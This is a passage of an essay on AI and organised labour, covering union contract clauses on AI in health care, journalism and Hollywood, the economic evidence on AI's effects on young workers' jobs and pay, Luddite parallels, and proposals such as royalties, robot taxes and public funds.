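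The group compromised on a task force with five members from each side, which shares information about planned technology and makes recommendations. Kaiser's more than 3,500 teams of workers and managers, which meet to improve their own departments, are to suggest uses for AI. *AI and Technology* (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025) promises that "employee input will be incorporated" into decisions about AI and commits Kaiser to inform the union of any new AI "for monitoring productivity and/or performance". But the task force cannot veto anything, and the article contains no new payment or guarantee of jobs, though it refers to an older agreement on employment and income security.

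Kochan and colleagues consider this the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to involve workers at every stage. They are well informed but not detached, because Kochan had proposed a framework for the talks to both sides. They also describe the agreement as a beginning. It will give workers influence only if the executives who buy technology attend the task force and listen. Despite their goodwill over AI, the two sides disagreed about money, and the wider contract talks led to two large stoppages, including a five-week strike in California and Hawaii. In April, Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced that workers had ratified new contracts.

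A notice clause protects workers better if an arbitrator can enforce it. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions by July 2026. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that Politico, without its union's permission, introduced AI reporting tools that made mistakes. The journalists forced the company into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. Game workers at Microsoft-owned ZeniMax won a contract that requires the company to notify their union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools.

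Consent was a central issue in Hollywood, where screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. DLA Piper (2023) lists AI among the subjects of the agreement that ended the strike. Showbiz411 reprinted the Writers Guild's summary of the terms under the inaccurate headline *A.I. Banned*. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but a studio may not require it. The studio must also tell writers if it gives them AI-produced material, and it cannot treat that material as the original source of a script, which could otherwise reduce a writer's credit and pay.

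Actors struck separately that year and won the right to refuse digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for any they allow. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, extended this approach in its 2025 contract for commercials. According to SAG-AFTRA, members approved the contract with 96.9 per cent of the vote, and it includes detailed rules on informed consent and payment for the use of AI.

**Pay** clauses are rarer, and the writers' 2026 agreement shows why they are hard to win. It kept all the protections from 2023 and added that studios must give written notice if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The guild may then ask to discuss the licence, "including any remuneration for writers", in the WGA's words, but it did not win a set rate. People with knowledge of the talks told TheWrap that the studios had not wanted to fix one in this round (*Writers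 Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*).

The guild also had to weigh AI against other priorities. Its health fund was running short, partly because the industry had fewer jobs, and the companies agreed to put in $280 million of new money. Most minimum rates rise by only 1.5 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in each of the next three. WGA (2026) announced in April that members had ratified the agreement by 4,282 votes to 456. It runs until May 2030, so if studios begin to license scripts on a large scale before then, the writers will have a right to discuss it with them but will not be able to strike over the studios' response until the contract ends.

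**Job security** clauses often look strong. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, quoted by AFT (2026), states that no union position "shall be eliminated through layoffs" as "a direct result" of generative AI. In October 2026 workers at a Washington bookshop ratified a contract, covering seven people, under which AI may enhance their work but cannot replace or displace human labour. Their union's national bargaining department supplied the wording, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*, so even a tiny group of workers could get a clause they might not have known how to write.

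The Yale dispute suggests a weakness in the Illinois wording. The university could not dismiss a secretary because of AI, but the quoted sentence would not require it to replace her when she retired. The union would also have to show that AI directly caused any layoffs, and an employer can usually point to a tight budget too. The booksellers' clause is broader because it prohibits replacing labour as well as laying people off. But a union might still struggle to prove that a vacancy stayed empty because of AI.

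**Bans** on AI are the rarest of the terms unions have won. The clearest example is the Atlantic coast dockworkers' contract, which forbids employers to use AI for clerical work. The actors wanted to limit synthetic performers, characters that AI generates without copying any particular person. In the actors' 2026 agreement, producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film or programme. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes this statement as part of a memorandum of understanding. If producers begin to use such performers more widely, the union will get notice and a right to bargain.

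SAG-AFTRA's leaders expect the clause, together with arbitration, to confine synthetic performers to unusual cases. Critics in the union told RedShark News that the test is too vague and that studios will see how far they can push it. The critics have a point, because a synthetic actor who never tires and can perform any stunt might make a film better or only make it cheaper, and an arbitrator would have to decide which. But the clause gives the union grounds for arbitration, and without it a producer would not have to justify using a synthetic performer.

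Of the actors who voted on the agreement, 91.4 per cent approved it. Only 19.3 per cent of eligible members voted, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it. The low turnout could mean that most members were content, or that many work too little under the contract to care. The agreement will raise basic pay by 3 per cent a year until June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

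Unions in Canada are asking for similar clauses. In October 2026 two large public-sector unions in Ontario, OPSEU and CUPE, were raising AI in their contract talks. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) cites an arbitration ruling as a sign that employers were resisting.

### How many workers are covered?

Unions represented about 16.5 million American workers in 2025, according to an Economic Policy Institute analysis reported by Axios. This was the highest number in sixteen years, but only 11.2 per cent of the workforce. The share covered by an AI clause must be smaller, since many union contracts have none. The Kaiser agreement covers 62,000 workers, about 0.4 per cent of those represented by unions.

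Some workers are also much more likely than others to have a union that could bargain over AI. Unions represent about 36 per cent of workers in education, training and libraries, but only 4.4 per cent of those in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent of those in finance. Axios reports growing interest in unions among technology workers, who had thought that high pay and scarce skills protected them.

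American law makes it slow to turn that interest into contracts, because workers normally have to win recognition one company at a time, by majority support. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 people who were organising technology workers in the United States. They described unstable workplaces, divided between employees and contractors, where it was harder to build a majority. The study recruited people who were already active, and three of its four authors had been heavily involved in union campaigns, so it is a better guide to the obstacles than to how many technology workers want a union.

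In much of Western Europe, a union can instead bargain with the employers of a whole industry, and the agreement may cover workers who never joined the union. Collective agreements cover about half of employees in Germany and nearly all of them in France and Italy. A 2022 European Union directive requires governments to draw up a plan to promote collective bargaining if coverage is below 80 per cent. In the United States, none of the occupations above comes close to that level. These figures count workers with any collective agreement, whether or not it mentions AI.

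The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that the United States should move towards industry-wide bargaining. Hollywood already has a version of this, because one association negotiates for all the major studios. A studio that agrees to pay actors for digital replicas therefore knows its main rivals must pay too. The NewsGuild, by contrast, has to win its AI clauses one newspaper or website at a time, and each publisher can object that its competitors can still use AI as they please.

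## How far do the old arguments apply to AI?

Unions bargaining over AI make many of the arguments that printers and dockworkers made. Most of these arguments apply only if people lose work or pay, and economists still disagree about how much AI has reduced either. The clearest signs of harm so far are among young people looking for their first office jobs.

### Is AI lowering employment or pay?

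The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no widespread job losses across the economy.

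Employers hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, but did not shed them any faster than other young workers. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found a similar pattern in American unemployment. It has risen more in exposed occupations because people there take longer to find a new job, while the rate at which they leave or lose jobs has not gone up.

AI may not be the main reason for the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Between 2022 and 2024, a large government survey showed a gap of only 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll records. Iscenko and Curto Millet, cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began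 falling before ChatGPT came out, as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, but they call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

Figures for new graduates are mixed too. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, puts their unemployment rate at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

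The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, people who used chatbots earned and worked about as much as similar people who did not, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Young Danes in exposed occupations had lost ground, as in America, but no more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at others. This counts against AI as the cause, though a firm without chatbots might also hire fewer people if it expected to automate soon. The records end in December 2024, and AI has become much more capable since.

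More recent American data suggest that pay has suffered. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared highly exposed occupations with slightly exposed ones, before and after ChatGPT, in industries such as finance, information and professional services. By 2025, median hourly pay in the highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to the slightly exposed ones. Pay in job advertisements had fallen by 8.7 per cent in relative terms by 2026. Junior staff, including those over 40, lost most, while senior staff showed no clear loss. Because these falls are relative, pay in exposed jobs may only have grown more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found little difference in base pay, even among young new recruits.

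Azar and colleagues also tried to measure bargaining power. Exposed workers became 2.8 percentage points less likely to move straight to another job in a given year, a drop of more than a quarter. Whether they left also depended less on what their employer paid, so a firm could pay them less and lose fewer of them than it would have before. Workers often complain that machines weaken their position in this way, but figures to support the complaint are rare.

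The same economists have looked at graduates in general. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), American graduates earned about 87 per cent more than other workers in 2022 and 78 per cent more in 2026. AI exposure accounted for roughly 28 per cent of the drop, though the economists did not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The blog's author doubted that AI was responsible.

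*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment and total wages rose on average in sectors more exposed to AI, but fell where AI mostly replaced people's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found that young people's employment fell where workers mainly handed tasks over to AI, but not where they mainly used it for help.

Young people are probably finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, and pay in those occupations has probably grown more slowly than elsewhere. How much of either change is due to AI is much less certain.

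### The old arguments, one by one

| Argument | What carries over | What is different with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines lower pay | A cheaper way to do skilled work lowers the value of the skill | The losses so far fall mostly on newcomers |
| Workers should share the gains | Many people gain while a few lose heavily | AI has no obvious unit to charge for, and office workers have few work rules to sell |
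| Workers should have a say | Employers decide how to use the technology, and staff must follow orders | Many workers start using it themselves, and it keeps changing |
| Machines do worse work | Buyers cannot always judge quality | AI is improving quickly, and poor output also burdens people who never bought it |
| Workers owe something to those who come later | Incumbent workers can protect themselves at newcomers' expense | The people who lose most may never have been hired |

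**Lower pay.** The power loom reduced the value of a weaver's training, and AI may be reducing the value of schooling to some extent. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, argue that AI supplies knowledge that people can write down and teach, but not the judgement that comes from practice. In occupations highly exposed to AI, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 per cent more pay before ChatGPT and about 6.9 per cent more afterwards. They estimate that a graduate with fifteen years' experience in such an occupation earns about 3 per cent less than if ChatGPT had made no difference. On a salary of $80,000, that is about $2,500 a year.

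The schooling result depends on how the economists treat the highest earners, whose exact pay is hidden in the government survey. Most of the effect disappeared when they gave all these people the same average figure, but it came back when they applied one pay ceiling to every year.

Deskilling can also help people who lacked the skill. In the invented weaving workshop, the labourers gained from the looms that cost the weavers money. Danish chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work that required no formal qualification. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, although people often change jobs because the new one pays more.

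**A share of the gains.** The Pacific dockworkers' claim to a "share of the machine" applies to AI with little change. Among Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both the chatbots and training, 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet even people who reported large benefits earned no more than comparable non-users. Most chatbot users spent the saved time on other tasks, so any gain either went to their employers or customers or was smaller than the users thought.

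A union that wants a say over AI may have to persuade its own members as well as the employer, because many office workers, unlike the weavers who faced power looms, have brought the technology to work themselves. Even at Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided any, about 40 per cent of workers in occupations exposed to AI had used them on the job. Having a say at the time of purchase also gives a union less control over AI than it did over a crane, because a software company can change what its product does after the union has agreed to it.

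Workers still have reason to want a say, because choosing to use a chatbot is different from having a manager set targets that nobody could meet without one.

**Quality.** The framework knitters had a good case when customers could not tell a cut-up stocking from a sound one. People who rely on AI for legal or medical advice may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. But this objection gets weaker as AI improves.

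Bad output can also harm people other than the buyer. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, warns of "slop spam", a flood of poor AI-generated work. Science depends on researchers checking one another's papers, and they have to spend time on a worthless paper before they can reject it. Reviewers did not ask for these papers, so the usual reply to the knitters, that customers can choose for themselves, does not apply to them.

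The argument about workers who come later seems stronger for AI than for most earlier machines. American telephone operators suffered when dialling arrived, but the next generation of young women mostly found other work. With AI, the pattern so far looks like the reverse, since experienced workers have kept their jobs while young people have struggled to get hired.

Experienced workers may even benefit. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which novices learn by doing simple work beside experts. If AI does the simple work, fewer people become experts, and the pay of existing experts rises relative to that of novices. A union of experienced staff would then have little financial reason to fight for entry-level jobs. The San Francisco longshoremen worked beside the B-men they left out of their bargain, but a law firm's staff may never meet the trainees it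 does not hire.

### Who supplied the skill?

AI companies train their models on books, articles, pictures and computer code, and the models may then compete with the people who produced that work. The dockworkers' case was different, because the crane's abilities did not come from their work. American musicians are the closest precedent, since they played on the records that replaced live bands.

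Inventors have always borrowed from craftsmen to some degree. Whoever designed a shearing frame had to watch croppers at work. Young writers also learn from novelists' books, and nobody pays the novelists for what they learn. But AI companies have to copy the works themselves, in enormous numbers, and in most cases they did not ask permission first.

Williams compares this to enclosure, the process by which English landowners turned shared land into private property. Williams also cites research by Kandpal and Raffel that implies training material would be the largest cost of building a major model if companies had to pay people to produce it. Yet the people who did produce it are receiving a few billion dollars, most of it from one legal settlement.

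The comparison with enclosure has a weakness, as Williams partly accepts. A villager who lost the common had nowhere to graze a cow, but a scientific paper is just as useful to other readers after a company has trained a model on it. The authors' loss must come from something else, such as fewer sales or commissions.

Replacing all the writing used to train a model would also be very expensive, but leaving out any one book would hardly affect the model. An extra worker in a highly mechanised mill likewise added very little to output. A writer who bargains alone can therefore expect a low price, which is a good reason for writers to bargain as a group, as the musicians did.

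The large settlement ended *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that authors brought against the company that makes the Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law, but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, to settle the piracy claim. The settlement did not establish a royalty on training, and the payment did not depend on whose work the model might replace.

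That same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against another group of authors because they had offered too little evidence of harm. But he thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing works. James Petrillo, the musicians' leader, had made a similar complaint about records. Neither ruling binds other courts, and many cases were still under way when Williams wrote in October 2026.

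Some publishers have sold licences to train AI models on their books. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence, kept the same amount for itself, and let authors refuse. Many workers will never receive such an offer, because copyright in what they write at work usually belongs to their employer. A newspaper can license its archive without paying its reporters anything extra. American screenwriters have won only the right to be told about such licences and to discuss them.

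Even a generous licence would be closer to pay than to compensation for loss, because the money would go to people whose work a company has copied, including those who lose nothing to AI. A payroll clerk whose job disappears may have written nothing that a model learned from, and so would have no claim. A fund could give some of the licence money to displaced clerks, but writers might object, as recording musicians did when Petrillo diverted their fees to other members.

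### More occupations and weaker unions

AI could affect many trades at once. Bootmaking employed one English worker in thirty in 1851, while the occupations more exposed to AI employed 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP records in 2022. ADP's clients have more exposed jobs than the average firm, and many exposed jobs will survive. But the breadth still matters because displaced workers' best hope has usually been another trade. Many young women who would once have been telephone operators became typists or secretaries, and a single AI system can now do parts of all three jobs.

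Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". His company sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing this, but if he is right, the usual reassurance about new jobs fails because AI would do the new work too. That has not happened yet. In Denmark, AI had created new tasks, such as checking its output, for about 8 per cent of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots and about 17 per cent of those whose employers promoted them.

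AI is also spreading quickly, though not faster than every earlier technology. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite evidence that people took up generative AI at work about as fast as they took up the personal computer. The threshing machine took a century to spread. Slow change gives people time to adjust, but a student who began a four-year degree in 2022 had little chance to react to ChatGPT.

Printers and Pacific dockworkers won good terms because their employers could not easily replace them. Few American office workers have a union, and AI may be hurting some people by keeping them from being hired for office jobs in the first place. Unions would find this harder to resist than dismissals, which they can answer by threatening to strike, because people who were never hired cannot strike.

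Office workers have some bargaining power while firms still need people to check AI's work and adapt it to their business. New York's printers used a similar position to win jobs for life in 1974.

Money will not satisfy everyone. Some people think a therapist or a member of the clergy should be human however good the software becomes, and a royalty does not address that objection. The musicians' union said that recorded music debased the art, and later accepted a payment on every record. The payment helped musicians find work but did not resolve the complaint about art. People who object on principle need a right to refuse, like the one actors have won over digital copies of themselves, or a rule that keeps a person in the job.

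### Royalties, taxes and public funds

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, which proposes ways to share the gains from AI. They want a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the money going to workers harmed by AI. They would require large corporations to give workers at least 20 per cent of their stock and let them elect at least 45 per cent of the board. They also propose a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, to share out the remaining work.

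| Method | Who pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty | Employers or producers, on each unit | Workers or their fund |
| Buyout of work rules | Employers, usually a fixed sum | Workers with rules to give up |
| Robot tax | Large corporations | Workers harmed by AI |
| Shares for workers | Existing shareholders | People who work for the company |
| Public fund | Companies or taxpayers | Everyone |

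A robot tax is the closest of these to a royalty, but it is harder to define. Anyone can count containers or tons of coal, but it is much less clear whether a word processor becomes a robot when it corrects spelling, suggests sentences or writes the whole letter. A tax on each piece of text that a model produces would be easier to calculate, but it would fall equally on a nurse asking for advice and a firm replacing its clerks.

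The miners' royalty gave an advantage to coal companies that avoided the union, and the musicians' charge on television sent recording work abroad. A national tax on automation would cover both union and non-union firms, though companies could still move work to another country. The philosopher Tom Parr doubted that people would choose such a tax unless machines spread far faster than they were spreading in 2022, which may soon happen.

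Giving workers shares would let them gain as a company grew. But if a firm dismissed half its staff and then gave shares to the rest, the people who had lost most would get nothing. The Pacific dockworkers' fund had a similar fault, since it rewarded existing workers and excluded newcomers.

A public fund avoids this by paying everybody. In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year to a fund that would pay all American adults. It would include young people who never got a first job, and nobody would have to prove that AI was to blame. But it would divide the money among many more people. In the earlier example of 100 workers, two lost £100 a week each while the rest gained £5 each. A fund with £200 a week could cover both losses, but if it paid everyone equally, each of the two would get £2.

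Most office workers would find it hard to negotiate a buyout, because they have few work rules to sell. Those with a union could offer cooperation instead. An employer that wants experienced staff to teach an AI system how they do their jobs will probably pay more for their help before they have taught it than afterwards.

### Who is a Luddite now?

In December 2025 Sanders called for a halt to building data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on. Critics called him a Luddite, which he denied. Nichols (2026), who has written a book with Sanders, thinks in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance* that Sanders had no need to deny it. Nichols quotes several writers who have reclaimed the name, including the journalist Brian Merchant ("We should be Luddites") and the novelist Cory Doctorow. They argue that the Luddites understood machines well and objected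 to how employers used them.

Young people have also taken up the name. *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026) mentions a New York group called the Luddite Club and reports that The Wall Street Journal declared 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer". But the technology investor David Friedberg uses the word as an insult.

Writers who reclaim the name "Luddite" are right about Nottinghamshire, where knitters spared many employers who paid well. They tend to say less about Yorkshire. Nichols describes the croppers there as resisting power looms, but they opposed the shearing frame and wanted it gone. An AI critic who wants better terms resembles the knitters, and one who wants no AI in a trade resembles the croppers.

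The historian Jason Resnikoff instead compares the excitement about AI with the excitement about "automation" in the 1950s. He told Checa that employers used this vague word to make their own decisions look like the natural course of progress, and that they now use "AI" in the same way. Unions were afraid of seeming to oppose progress, so they stopped asking for control over how people worked and asked only to protect jobs. Resnikoff says he is not a Luddite and welcomes machines that make work safer. He admires the screenwriters for showing in 2023 that a union could refuse a technology without looking foolish, even though they got only "a half measure".

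His description of language models as "narrow tools" already looks dated. But newspapers in New York and London used similar typesetting technology and treated their printers very differently, which supports his view that people decide what a machine does to workers. Still, employers are not entirely free to choose, because one that turns down a cheaper method may lose customers to a competitor that uses it.

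Other critics think the fear of AI repeats an old mistake. When Sanders's staff predicted that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, dismissed the prediction as "Luddite legerdemain". The staff had got the figure by asking ChatGPT to assess job descriptions, and they admitted that the method was limited.

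The critics are right that past predictions of permanent mass unemployment have failed, but those failures don't show that a particular worker's job is safe. The Nottinghamshire knitters complained about what certain hosiers were paying for stockings, and made no forecast about national employment.
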